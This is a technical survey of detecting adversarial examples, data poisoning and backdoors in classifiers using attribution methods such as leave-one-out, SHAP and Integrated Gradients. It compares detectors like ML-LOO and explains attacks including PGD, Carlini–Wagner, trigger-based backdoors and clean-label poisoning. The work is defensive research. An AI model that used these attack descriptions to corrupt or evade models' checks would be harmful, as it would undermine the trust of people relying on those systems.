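# Using Explanations to Detect Adversarial Examples and Data Poisoning in Classifiers

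## Attacks on classifiers and the explanations used to look for them

A classifier is a trained program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam or legitimate, or photographs of road signs into sign types. An attacker can make a classifier fail by altering the inputs it receives in use or by tampering with the data it learns from. Ordinary accuracy tests often miss both attacks, because the classifier may fail only on inputs that the attacker has altered or chosen.

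Researchers originally developed explanation methods to make neural networks less opaque. Given a prediction, such a method identifies the parts of the input, or the training examples, that the prediction rests on. This information might also expose an attack. If a network labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign because of a small sticker, an explanation that highlights the sticker gives the defender evidence that the label alone does not. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a common abbreviation in security research), Noppel and Wressnegger describe the hope that explanations can uncover such attacks. They doubt that current methods can do so, since an attacker can manipulate the explanations too.

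### Altered inputs and altered training data

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a trained classifier gets it wrong. Write $x$ for the original input, $y$ for its correct class and $F$ for the classifier. The attacker wants a perturbation $\delta$ such that

$$F(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon .$$

The second condition is the perturbation bound. The number $\epsilon$ limits the size of the attacker's change, and $p$ determines how that size is measured. With $p=0$ the norm counts the features that changed, with $p=2$ it is the straight-line distance, and with $p=\infty$ it is the largest change to any single feature. An $L_\infty$ bound of 8 brightness levels out of 255 therefore lets every pixel in a picture change, but by at most 8 levels. The bound is an imperfect proxy for what a person would not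 notice, since a sticker changes few pixels but is easy to see.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce the class the attacker chose. Three algorithms are very common in experiments. The fast gradient sign method changes every feature by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the classifier's error. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings the result back within the allowed perturbation size. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class.

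Data poisoning happens during training. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines it as an attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. In label flipping, the crudest form, the attacker changes some of the labels but not the inputs, which tends to make the model worse overall. Targeted poisoning aims to change the model's predictions on a few particular inputs while leaving its other predictions intact.

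A backdoor is a hidden rule, usually learned from poisoned data, that makes the model give the attacker's chosen output when a trigger is present. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) traces the idea to 2017, when Gu and colleagues put a small pixel pattern on handwritten digits and gave the marked digits a false label. With one training image in ten poisoned, the trigger worked more than 99% of the time, and accuracy on clean digits fell by only 0.17%. The same year, Chen and colleagues used a pair of black-framed glasses as the trigger against a face recogniser. With about one image in ten thousand poisoned, it worked more than 90% of the time. Testing either model on clean data would not have revealed the backdoor.

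A trigger can be spread across the whole image. Guo and colleagues also describe an attack that warps the image slightly, which looks like a small change of viewpoint, and it succeeds nearly every time on four standard datasets. A heatmap can highlight a patch far more easily than a warp.

Clean-label poisoning is data poisoning in which the attacker cannot set the labels. In an ordinary backdoor attack, the poisoned images come from other classes but carry the target class's label, so a person who looks through the data may spot a "7" labeled "1". The poisoned images in a clean-label attack belong to the target class, so checking labels against images does not reveal them.

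### Where a defender can look

These attacks leave traces in different places.

| Attack | In the training data | In the finished model | In the live input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Nothing | Nothing the attacker put there | The perturbation |
| Label flipping | Wrong labels | Lower accuracy | Nothing |
| Targeted poisoning | Altered examples | Errors on a few chosen inputs | Nothing |
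| Backdoor | Examples that carry the trigger | The hidden rule | The trigger |

The backdoor row has the most entries because these attacks can be detected in both the training data and the test data. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both. Targeted poisoning is harder to detect at test time, since the input that the model gets wrong may be an ordinary photograph.

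What a defender can inspect depends on who trained the model. A company that trains its own model can examine the training data, remove suspect examples and train again. Checking the data with explanations requires a model already trained on the suspect data, because the explanations are of a model's predictions.

A company that buys a model, or pays someone else to train it, usually never sees the training data, but it can still inspect the finished model. Guo and colleagues distinguish white-box defences, which use the weights and internal activations, from black-box defences, which use only inputs and outputs. Either kind may also use a small set of inputs that the defender knows to be clean. The defender can inspect the model before it does any harm, but has no example of the trigger and must search for it.

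When a defender checks inputs as they arrive, any trigger or perturbation is present in the input being checked, but the time to detect it is limited. Guo and colleagues give the example of autonomous driving, where a detector must decide in time for the car to act. The defender needs the model's outputs, often its gradients, and some clean inputs to learn what a normal explanation looks like.

### How feature attribution works

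A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. When the features are pixels, the scores form an attribution map with the same shape as the image. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's score for one class on an input $x$ with $d$ features, usually the raw score before conversion to a probability.

The input gradient is the simplest attribution:

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

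The gradient with respect to feature $i$ measures how fast the score would change if that feature changed slightly. Multiplying it by the feature's value $x_i$ gives a variant called gradient × input.

Leave-one-out, or occlusion, works by experiment. Replace feature $i$ with a neutral value, run the model again and record the drop:

$$f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}).$$

For images, the usual practice is to cover one patch at a time. The neutral value comes from a baseline, $x^0$, which is an input chosen to represent the absence of content, such as a black image or a blank text.

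Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$(x_i - x_i^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x^0 + \alpha(x - x^0)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

Its attributions add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x^0)$, a property known as completeness. It averages gradients because the gradient at a single point can be misleading. Where the score has levelled off, even a very important feature has a gradient near zero.

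SHAP borrows a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a joint payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's score when only the features in the set $S$ are present, and $N$ the set of all features. Feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracketed term is what feature $i$ adds to a given set of features, and the weights average this over every order in which the features could be added. An exact calculation needs $2^d$ evaluations. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features, so the software estimates the values by sampling.

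LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's score on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The fitted coefficients are the attributions. Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, the standard design for images. It takes the grids of activations in the last convolutional layer, weights each grid by how strongly the class score responds to it, and adds them. It then sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image, which gives a coarse but readable map. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and works backward one layer at a time, dividing the score among the units in proportion to what each contributed, until all of it has been assigned to the input.

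Leave-one-out, LIME and the sampling form of SHAP only need to query the model, so they can be used on a bought-in model behind an interface, but they require many queries. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, mention methods of this sort that take hours for one image. The other methods need access to the network's internals and are much faster. A plain gradient takes one backward pass, and Integrated Gradients typically takes 20 to 300 steps.

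These methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Sarpong and Commey use the example of the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$. Integrated Gradients with the baseline $(0,0)$ gives each feature ½. With the baseline $(1,0)$, it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs from the baseline. Leave-one-out with the baseline $(0,0)$ gives each feature 1, because setting either one to 0 makes the product 0, so the attributions sum to twice the function's output. A backdoor whose trigger has two necessary parts would behave much like this product.

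Training-data attribution scores each training example by how much it affected a given prediction. The clearest definition of this effect is how much the prediction changes when the model is retrained without that example. Measuring it for a million examples would take a million training runs, so practical methods estimate it. The best-known method, the influence function, requires no retraining. Training-data attribution is well suited to detecting targeted poisoning, where the input contains nothing suspicious and the error comes from a few altered training examples.

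### A small classifier by hand

Suppose a spam filter adds up four features. Each occurrence of the word "free" adds 2 to the spam score, each link adds 1.5, a sender known to the recipient subtracts 1, and there is a constant of −1. A positive total means spam. Suppose also that an attacker has slipped into the training data some spam messages containing a nonsense word, all labelled legitimate, and that training has given the nonsense word a weight of −6:

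$$f(x) = 2x_{\text{free}} + 1.5x_{\text{links}} - x_{\text{known}} - 6x_{\text{nonsense}} - 1 .$$

The baseline is the empty message. The table gives the gradient × input attributions for three messages: a spam message containing the word "free" once and two links, the same message with the trigger word added, and an ordinary note from a known sender.

| | Clean spam | Spam with trigger | Note from a known sender |
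|---|---|---|---|
| "free" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Links | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Known sender | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Nonsense word | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Constant | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Score** | **4 (spam)** | **−2 (legitimate)** | **−2 (legitimate)** |

The trigger, a nonsense word, changes a confident "spam" into "legitimate" and now receives 6 of the 11 units of absolute attribution. The evidence for spam is still present, but the trigger outweighs it. The messages in the last two columns both score −2, so nobody could tell them apart from the filter's output, even though one passes because the recipient knows the sender and the other passes because of the trigger.

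The choice of method hardly matters here. Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient × input, leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients and a common form of layer-wise relevance propagation all give the same attributions on a linear model when the baseline is zero. SHAP gives the same result, since the nonsense word lowers the score by 6 whichever other features are present. The exception is the plain gradient, which equals the weights, (2, 1.5, −1, −6), for every message and so does not change when the trigger is present. It might still help a defender inspecting the trained filter, because a weight of −6 on a nonsense word is strange, though it would be harder to notice in a filter with fifty thousand words.

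In this example, a detector that flags messages whose attribution is concentrated on one feature would flag the wrong message. All of the innocent note's attribution is on one feature, the known sender, while only 55% of the triggered spam's attribution is on the trigger. The defender needs clean examples to learn which features the classifier normally relies on for legitimate messages.

An adversarial example changes the attributions less noticeably. For example, a linear classifier might take a greyscale image of 100 × 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1 and weights averaging 0.02 in size. If an attacker shifts each pixel by 0.03 in the harmful direction, the score moves by 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.03 = 6, as much as it did with the nonsense word, but an average pixel's attribution changes by only 0.0006. No single pixel stands out on the map, so any detector must pick up the change from the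 pattern as a whole.

### The assumption behind the approach

Every method of this kind assumes that an attacked prediction rests on different evidence from a normal one, and that the explanation shows the difference. In the spam filter, both assumptions hold by construction. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Integrated Gradients and SHAP express any model's output at a given input as a baseline score plus a sum of feature contributions, and LIME fits a linear model around that input. A deep network's prediction can therefore be explained in the same form as the spam filter's score, but only experiments can show whether the contributions still single out the attack.

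Checking the evidence behind a prediction can produce false alarms and can also miss attacks. A model may rely on a spurious correlation, in which a feature predicts the label in the training data but has no real bearing on it, such as a photographer's watermark that appears on most pictures of horses. The attribution map of a watermarked horse may look just like that of an image with a backdoor trigger, though nobody attacked the model. With targeted poisoning, the model may misclassify an ordinary photograph based on its ordinary features, so the map looks normal even though the prediction is wrong.

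Whether an explanation reveals an attack depends on the explanation method. In *SoK*, Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022) tested several methods on security tasks, including the detection of adversarial images. The spread of the plain gradient's attributions differed between clean and adversarial images, while Integrated Gradients showed no statistically significant difference. This is nearly the reverse of the spam filter result, where the plain gradient was the only method that did not reveal the attack. The results probably differ because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere, whereas a deep network's gradient may change sharply across a small perturbation. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along the path from a baseline to the image, and the paths for a clean image and its adversarial version almost coincide. If so, the averaging that makes the explanation steadier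 also removes the difference that would reveal the attack.

A defender also cannot assume that attribution methods are roughly interchangeable. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A claim that explanations detect an attack therefore applies to the method, baseline and kind of model tested, and may not hold if any of these changes.

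### Measuring a detector

A detector turns an explanation into a suspicion score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Guo and colleagues evaluate detectors by the true positive rate, the share of attacked cases caught, and the true negative rate, the share of clean cases let through. Most experiments report the complement of the latter, the false positive rate, which is the share of clean cases that the detector wrongly flags:

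$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{clean cases flagged}}{\text{all clean cases}} .$$

Lowering the threshold raises both the catch rate (the true positive rate) and the false positive rate. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. AUROC equals the probability that the detector scores a random attacked case above a random clean one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

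Suppose a detector gives three attacked inputs the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four clean inputs 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The attacked input scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs of one attacked and one clean input, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. At a threshold of 0.45, the detector catches two of the three attacks but also flags one of the four clean inputs. That false positive rate would be far too high for a mail service filtering its customers' messages, despite the high AUROC. Published results often give only the AUROC, which doesn't show how many attacks the detector would catch at an acceptable false positive rate. Even a rate of 1% means ten thousand false alarms in every million clean inputs, and where attacks are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber them.

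## Spotting an adversarial input from its attribution map

An attribution map holds hundreds or thousands of scores, which a detector must reduce to a single number, such as a measure of their spread. In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that the scores spread more widely on adversarial images than on clean ones, and they built a detector that uses this difference. They conjecture that an attack pushes an image into an unstable region of the classifier, where removing even one pixel can change the output a lot.

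### The spread of leave-one-out scores

The detector uses leave-one-out attribution, with zero as the neutral value and the probability of the class that the classifier chose as the output. From the resulting scores $\phi(x)$ it computes the interquartile range (IQR), the gap between the 75th and the 25th percentile:

$$\mathrm{IQR}(\phi(x)) = Q_{0.75}(\phi(x)) - Q_{0.25}(\phi(x)).$$

The detector flags an input if the IQR is above the threshold. The defender can set the threshold using only clean images, by choosing how many of them the detector may flag.

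The table shows two invented maps of eight pixels each.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Adversarial image | 0.11 | −0.08 | 0.25 | 0.02 | −0.15 | 0.18 | −0.03 | 0.06 |

With eight scores, the 25th percentile is the second smallest and the 75th is the sixth smallest. For the clean image these are 0.00 and 0.02, so the IQR is 0.02. For the adversarial image they are −0.08 and 0.11, so the IQR is 0.19. Any IQR threshold between 0.02 and 0.19 separates the two images.

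The largest score in the table belongs to the clean image, but a single extreme score does not change the IQR, which is high only when many pixels each move the prediction up or down by a moderate amount. That score does raise the standard deviation, so the two maps have similar values, 0.10 for the clean one and 0.12 for the adversarial one. Yang and colleagues also tried the standard deviation and the median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance of a score from the median. All three measures worked on their data, with the IQR slightly ahead.

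Ghorbani and colleagues had earlier found that small perturbations can change gradient-based maps even when nobody is trying to change the prediction. A wide spread might therefore indicate any small disturbance, such as camera noise. Yang and colleagues argue that the sensitivity comes from the model rather than the attribution method, and cite evidence that networks trained to resist attacks have steadier maps. Their experiments don't settle whether harmless noise would also produce a wide spread, because they compare adversarial images with untouched originals and not with originals carrying harmless noise of the same size.

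### Attacks that leave the classifier confident

The single-layer detector works on adversarial images near the decision boundary, where the classifier scores the wrong class only slightly above the right one. But an attacker can use the confidence setting in the Carlini–Wagner attack to require a wider margin. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the IQR of the output layer fails when attacks vary in confidence, though they don't give a score.

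The way classifiers compute probabilities probably explains much of this. In a two-class classifier, a margin of $m$ between the raw scores gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-m})$. Suppose removing a certain pixel lowers the margin by 0.2. If the image sits just across the boundary, with $m=0.1$, the probability falls from 0.525 to 0.475, so the pixel's attribution score is 0.05. If the attacker has pushed the image to $m=5$, the probability falls from 0.9933 to 0.9918, and the same pixel's score is only 0.0015. All the attribution scores shrink, and the IQR shrinks with them until it resembles that of a confidently classified clean image. The single-layer detector may therefore be partly measuring low confidence, which a defender could read directly from the output. Yang and colleagues did not include a confidence check among the rival detectors they tested.

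Their remedy is to look inside the network. A high-confidence adversarial image starts out almost identical to its original and ends up firmly in another class, so its internal representation must drift away from the original's somewhere in between. Neurons in the middle layers may still carry signs of uncertainty that have vanished from the output. The multi-layer version therefore computes leave-one-out scores $\phi_{f_n}(x)$ for the activation $f_n(x)$ of each neuron $n$, just as for the output probability, and each neuron gets an IQR of its own. The neurons differ in scale, so no common threshold would suit them. A logistic regression learns a weight $w_n$ for each one and a constant $b$, and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

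$$P(\text{adversarial}\mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-b-\sum_n w_n\,\mathrm{IQR}(\phi_{f_n}(x))\big)} .$$

This method is called ML-LOO, for multi-layer leave-one-out. It needs no extra runs of the classifier, since each run already computes the middle layers, but leave-one-out already takes many runs. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 features if each colour channel counts separately, so checking it takes 3,073 runs. Unlike the simple threshold, the regression also needs adversarial examples to learn from.

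### How well ML-LOO detects known attacks

Yang and colleagues used three standard datasets. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour photographs in ten and a hundred classes respectively. For each attack, they made 2,000 adversarial images from test images that the classifier had labelled correctly. They trained the detectors on 1,000 of these and their originals, and tested them on the other 1,000 and their originals.

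The attacks included the three common ones and three others. DeepFool uses repeated linear approximations to move the input toward the nearest decision boundary, the Boundary Attack uses only the classifier's final decisions, and JSMA changes a small number of pixels. The three rival detectors examine hidden activations rather than attributions. KD+BU estimates both how densely clean examples surround the input and how uncertain the model is. LID estimates how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from the input. The Mahalanobis detector fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class and measures how far the input lies from the nearest distribution.

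The table gives the AUROC of each detector on CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer ResNet, a convolutional network. The last column gives the share of attacks that ML-LOO detected at a 1% false positive rate.

| Attack | KD+BU | LID | Mahalanobis | ML-LOO | ML-LOO, caught at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.623 | 0.990 | 0.962 | 0.995 | 86% |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.834 | 0.970 | 0.958 | 0.999 | 96% |
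| Fast gradient sign | 0.673 | 0.972 | 0.770 | 0.997 | 82% |
| DeepFool | 0.618 | 0.990 | 0.981 | 0.994 | 89% |
| Boundary Attack | 0.676 | 0.990 | 0.967 | 0.997 | 92% |
| JSMA | 0.614 | 0.986 | 0.941 | 0.981 | 46% |

ML-LOO leads on every attack except JSMA, where LID does slightly better. ML-LOO's AUROC is often only slightly higher than LID's, but its lead is large at a 1% false positive rate, where it detects 86% of the Carlini–Wagner images and LID detects 55%. On CIFAR-100 with a 121-layer DenseNet, another convolutional network, ML-LOO detects only 7% of Carlini–Wagner attacks at that rate, despite an AUROC of 0.958. A few unusual photographs can shift these detection rates, because a 1% false positive rate on 1,000 clean test images allows only ten false alarms.

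To test the multi-layer version on the problem it was designed for, Yang and colleagues trained every detector on attacks of mixed strength and tested it on weak, mixed and strong attacks. They varied the strength of Carlini–Wagner attacks through the confidence setting, and the strength of projected gradient descent attacks through the perturbation bound, which ranged from 1 to 8 brightness levels out of 255 in the mixed set.

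| Test attacks | Best rival, AUROC | ML-LOO, AUROC | ML-LOO, caught at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, low confidence | 0.641 | 0.711 | 12% |
| Carlini–Wagner, mixed | 0.649 | 0.840 | 25% |
| Carlini–Wagner, high confidence | 0.966 | 0.988 | 87% |
| Projected gradient descent, low | 0.606 | 0.767 | 9% |
| Projected gradient descent, mixed | 0.813 | 0.953 | 60% |
| Projected gradient descent, high | 0.962 | 0.996 | 89% |

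Middle-layer attributions make the high-confidence attacks detectable, but the weak attacks, which looked easy to detect in the earlier test, are now harder to detect. The regression fits one set of weights to attacks of every strength, and the weights that work for strong attacks seem to work badly for weak ones. An attacker who varied the strength at random, without knowing how the detector works, would get three in four Carlini–Wagner images past it at a 1% false positive rate. Attackers who know how it works are harder to stop, and a later section covers them.

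### SHAP signatures from a late layer

The difference in evidence may be easier to find in a classifier's neurons than in the pixels. In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) scored the neurons of the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. They started from Ilyas and colleagues' theory of adversarial examples, in which classifiers rely on both robust and non-robust features. Robust features, such as a car's wheels, are hard to alter without visibly changing the picture. Non-robust features are faint patterns that predict the class well but that a tiny perturbation can disrupt. If the theory is right, an attack should change the non-robust features and leave the robust ones mostly in place, and the resulting explanation should be a mixture that no clean image produces.

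For each input, SHAP assigns every penultimate neuron a score for every class, and these scores together form the input's signature. The CIFAR-10 network has 64 such neurons and ten classes, so each signature contains 640 scores. In an example from Fidel and colleagues, clean pictures of cars had five distinctive rows in their signatures, and clean pictures of cats had a characteristic cluster of scores. A car perturbed so that the network classified it as a cat kept two of the five car rows and acquired part of the cat cluster. When they projected all the signatures onto a plane, the clean images formed ten clusters, one per class, and the adversarial images formed an eleventh.

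A small neural network with three hidden layers then learns to tell clean signatures from adversarial ones. For CIFAR-10, it trained on 19,463 clean images and 10,134 adversarial images made with many attacks and settings. Its AUROC on separate test images was 0.966 for CIFAR-10 and 0.967 for MNIST.

How much of this is due to the explanation is less clear. The step from the penultimate layer to the raw class scores is linear in networks of this type. If SHAP explains those raw scores and treats the neurons as independent, the score of neuron $i$ for class $j$ is simply

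$$w_{ij}\,(a_i - \bar a_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the neuron's activation, $\bar a_i$ its average over the reference inputs and $w_{ij}$ the weight connecting it to the class. The 640 numbers would then be a fixed rescaling of 64 activations and would contain no more information than the activations do. The rescaling might still make the detector easier to train. A detector of the same size trained on the raw activations would have shown whether it does, but Fidel and colleagues report no such test.

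### Learning only what benign maps look like

ML-LOO and the SHAP detector learn from adversarial examples that the defender generates in advance. Ko and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*, dropped this requirement. Their detector learns what the maps of benign inputs look like and flags any map that does not fit that pattern.

They used the input gradient of the winning class as the map. Since a map for a "3" looks different from a map for a "7", they sorted the training maps by predicted class and trained a separate autoencoder for each. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Here it squeezes a map of 784 scores into 64 numbers and expands them again, and because it has practised only on benign maps, it should rebuild an unfamiliar one badly. For an input that the classifier assigns to class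 $c$, with autoencoder $g_c$ and reconstruction error $\mathcal{L}$, the detector raises an alarm when

$$\mathcal{L}\big(g_c(\phi(x)),\,\phi(x)\big) > t_c .$$

Each class has its own threshold $t_c$. PASA, a later detector described in the next section, also trains without adversarial examples, but it measures how the prediction and explanation change when noise is added.

Ko and Lim tested the method only on MNIST. With perturbations bounded at 0.1 on a pixel brightness scale of 0 to 1, the average AUROC over the ten classes was 0.958 for the fast gradient sign method and 0.994 for both projected gradient descent and the momentum iterative method, which accumulates the gradient from step to step. With the bound halved, the averages stayed above 0.95 for the fast gradient sign method and above 0.97 for the other two. Larger perturbations were easier to detect, which helps the defender because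 they also fool the classifier more often.

Ko and Lim also compared the method's detection accuracy with published figures for four earlier detectors, and the method ranked first or second in every case. Small differences in rank mean little, because the earlier figures came from another group's benchmark, which used an attack closely related to projected gradient descent for some of the tests. MNIST is also an unusually favourable dataset for this approach. Its digits are centred on a plain background, so benign gradient maps of the same digit are likely to resemble each other far more than maps of two dog photographs would. With photographs, an autoencoder might have to reconstruct such varied benign maps that it would reconstruct adversarial ones too.

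### Attacks missing from the training data

A defender seldom knows which attack to expect, so a detector's performance on unfamiliar attacks matters more than its performance on the ones used in training. All three studies tested detection of unfamiliar attacks, though in different ways.

| Detector | Adversarial examples in training | Unfamiliar attack | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-LOO, CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner only | DeepFool | 0.992 |
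| | | Boundary Attack | 0.994 |
| | | JSMA | 0.984 |
| | | Projected gradient descent | 0.879 |
| | | Fast gradient sign | 0.796 |
| SHAP signatures, CIFAR-10 | All attacks except the one tested | Each in turn | 0.965 |
| SHAP signatures, MNIST | All attacks except the one tested | Each in turn | 0.973 |
| Gradient autoencoders, MNIST | None | Fast gradient sign | 0.958 |
| | | Projected gradient descent | 0.994 |

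ML-LOO transfers almost perfectly to DeepFool and the Boundary Attack. Like the Carlini–Wagner attack it was trained on, both look for a perturbation that is small in straight-line distance and tend to stop just across the decision boundary. Against the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by a fixed amount, ML-LOO's AUROC drops from 0.997 to 0.796, and at a 1% false positive rate it catches 4% of the attacks instead of 82%. LID catches 7%, which contradicts Yang and colleagues' conclusion that ML-LOO keeps a significantly higher catch rate at low false positive rates. The projected gradient descent test probably used the mixed-strength images, because KD+BU scores exactly the same in this test as it did on those images. If so, ML-LOO's result should be compared with 0.953 rather than 0.999.

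The SHAP detector performed no worse when Fidel and colleagues withheld an attack from its training data, but they withheld only one combination of algorithm and distance measure at a time. If the test used projected gradient descent with one distance measure, the training data could still contain the same algorithm with another. This makes the test much easier than ML-LOO's, where the detector trained on one attack and had to detect all the others. The result may also mean that training on varied attacks is the best protection a supervised detector can have. Ko and Lim criticise SHAP signatures for performing worse on unknown attacks, but the published scores do not support this.

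The autoencoders are not trained on attacks, so they don't favour familiar ones, and the same ten were used for every attack and strength. On MNIST they score lower than ML-LOO, which scored 1.000 against both attacks after training on each. The gap is the detection performance the defender loses by not knowing the attack. An unsupervised detector also responds to anything unusual, so a badly written but unaltered "4" may produce a map as strange as an attack does. A supervised detector can learn to ignore such inputs if its clean training data contain enough of them.

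### Wider spread or smaller scores?

Attribution scores differ between clean and adversarial images, but the direction of the difference varies between studies. In *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks*, Saito and Wang (2019) compared clean and adversarial versions of 1,000 test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They used a version of Integrated Gradients from the SHAP software and found larger absolute scores on the clean images. They suggest that the network has too little evidence to justify its decision on an adversarial image. In ML-LOO, however, the adversarial images were the ones with many sizeable pixel scores.

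The two studies use different statistics, which alone could explain their conflicting results. If the largest score in the clean eight-pixel map above rises from 0.30 to 0.90, the map's average absolute score becomes 0.12, more than the adversarial map's 0.11, while the IQRs remain 0.02 and 0.19. Clean images would then have larger scores on average and a narrower spread. But this requires the clean image's evidence to be concentrated in a few pixels. Doubling every score in a map also doubles its IQR, so larger scores generally mean a wider spread.

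The strength of the attacks is another possible explanation. Saito and Wang illustrate their finding with an image of an elephant that the network classified correctly with 99.00% confidence and, after the attack, classified as a ping-pong ball with 99.21% confidence. If this example is typical, the network misclassified their adversarial images with high confidence, and Yang and colleagues concede that the spread at the output layer is unreliable for such images. The wide spread that ML-LOO relies on occurs in images near the decision boundary.

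Switching from leave-one-out to Integrated Gradients does not seem to reverse the effect on its own. Yang and colleagues found that the IQR of Integrated Gradients still detected three attacks on CIFAR-10, though less well than leave-one-out. Bhusal and colleagues found no significant difference with Integrated Gradients on the same dataset. They used a different network, a 50-layer ResNet, and a different attack, projected gradient descent.

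Their threshold experiment gives the clearest evidence on the question because it holds the attack constant. They measured the dispersion of attributions on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with two statistics, the MAD and the coefficient of IQR, and chose a fixed threshold for each combination of dataset and statistic. The coefficient of IQR is normally the IQR divided by the sum of the two quartiles, so it measures spread relative to the size of the scores. Precision is the share of flagged images that were adversarial, and recall, or the catch rate, is the share of adversarial images that were flagged.

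| Dataset | Statistic | Adversarial if | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Coefficient of IQR | below 0.925 | 99.38% | 93.64% |
| MNIST | MAD | above 0.011 | 82.89% | 82.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | Coefficient of IQR | below 0.5 | 90.12% | 82.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | MAD | below 0.75 | 99.63% | 93.50% |

On MNIST, adversarial images have a higher MAD but a lower coefficient of IQR, although both statistics measure spread. The MAD rule reverses between MNIST and CIFAR-10. The classifier also changed, so either it or the dataset could be responsible, or an inequality may be misprinted. If the results are correct as printed, changing either the statistic or the data can reverse the sign of the effect, even with the same attack. The opposite findings of Yang and colleagues and of Saito and Wang are then unsurprising, and neither is a general property of adversarial examples.

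A defender therefore cannot rely on a published study for the threshold, or even for whether to flag values above or below it, and has to determine both on the classifier in use. The better of the two statistics also differed between the datasets. If the MNIST test had equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, the MAD rule flagged about 17% of the clean ones, while thresholding the same statistic on CIFAR-10 flagged fewer than 1%.

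Detectors that learn from examples avoid the problem because they learn the direction from the data. Saito and Wang trained two standard classifiers on the SHAP values of 10,000 image pairs, with a fifth held out for testing. Logistic regression detected the attacks with about 99% accuracy, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, with 99.8%. All the attacks were versions of the basic iterative method, a relative of projected gradient descent, so these scores don't measure performance on unfamiliar attacks. They do show that attacks on large photographs leave a detectable signal in the SHAP values, although Bhusal and colleagues consider simple thresholds unsuitable for such images.

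Bhusal and colleagues also rated the explanations from eight attribution methods, averaging the results over their three security tasks. One measure was faithfulness, which is how well the attribution scores predict the effect of changing a feature. The plain gradient had the lowest faithfulness, at 0.105, compared with 0.777 for Integrated Gradients. The plain gradient was also the least stable under small changes to the input, while Integrated Gradients was the most stable. Yet the plain gradient separated clean images from adversarial ones, so a defender who wants both to detect adversarial inputs and to give the analyst an explanation may need two different methods.

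### Maps from vision transformers

The detectors above all examined convolutional networks. Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which split an image into patches and use learned attention to combine information across them. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Adversarial Example Detection of Vision Transformers for Trustworthy Edge Computing*, applied Grad-CAM to such a model and found that the maps also differ between benign and adversarial inputs. They attribute this to the perturbation shifting the input's features, which moves the model's attention away from where it would normally fall. Their detector tries to capture that deviation.

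Unlike the spread of the scores, a deviation in attention concerns which parts of the picture matter. It is also harder to measure in deployment. A researcher can compare the maps of an image and its perturbed copy, but a deployed detector receives only one of the two, so it needs a reference for where attention usually falls for that class. Such a reference is easier to build for centred objects than for street scenes. Other detectors, covered in a later section, compare the input with trusted examples instead.

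*Protego* (2025) uses transformers' attention weights. It examines six attacks on three pre-trained vision transformers using attention rollout, which combines the weights layer by layer to trace how much each patch contributed to the output, and a variant that also uses gradients. It then proposes a detector built on the transformer's internal workings. Bhusal and colleagues warn that attention weights are neither faithful nor stable as explanations, but their results with the plain gradient suggest that the weights may still be useful for detection. The practical advantage of attention rollout is that it needs only one run of the model, whereas leave-one-out would need more than 150,000 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for these models.

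## Masking or adding noise to an input and watching the explanation

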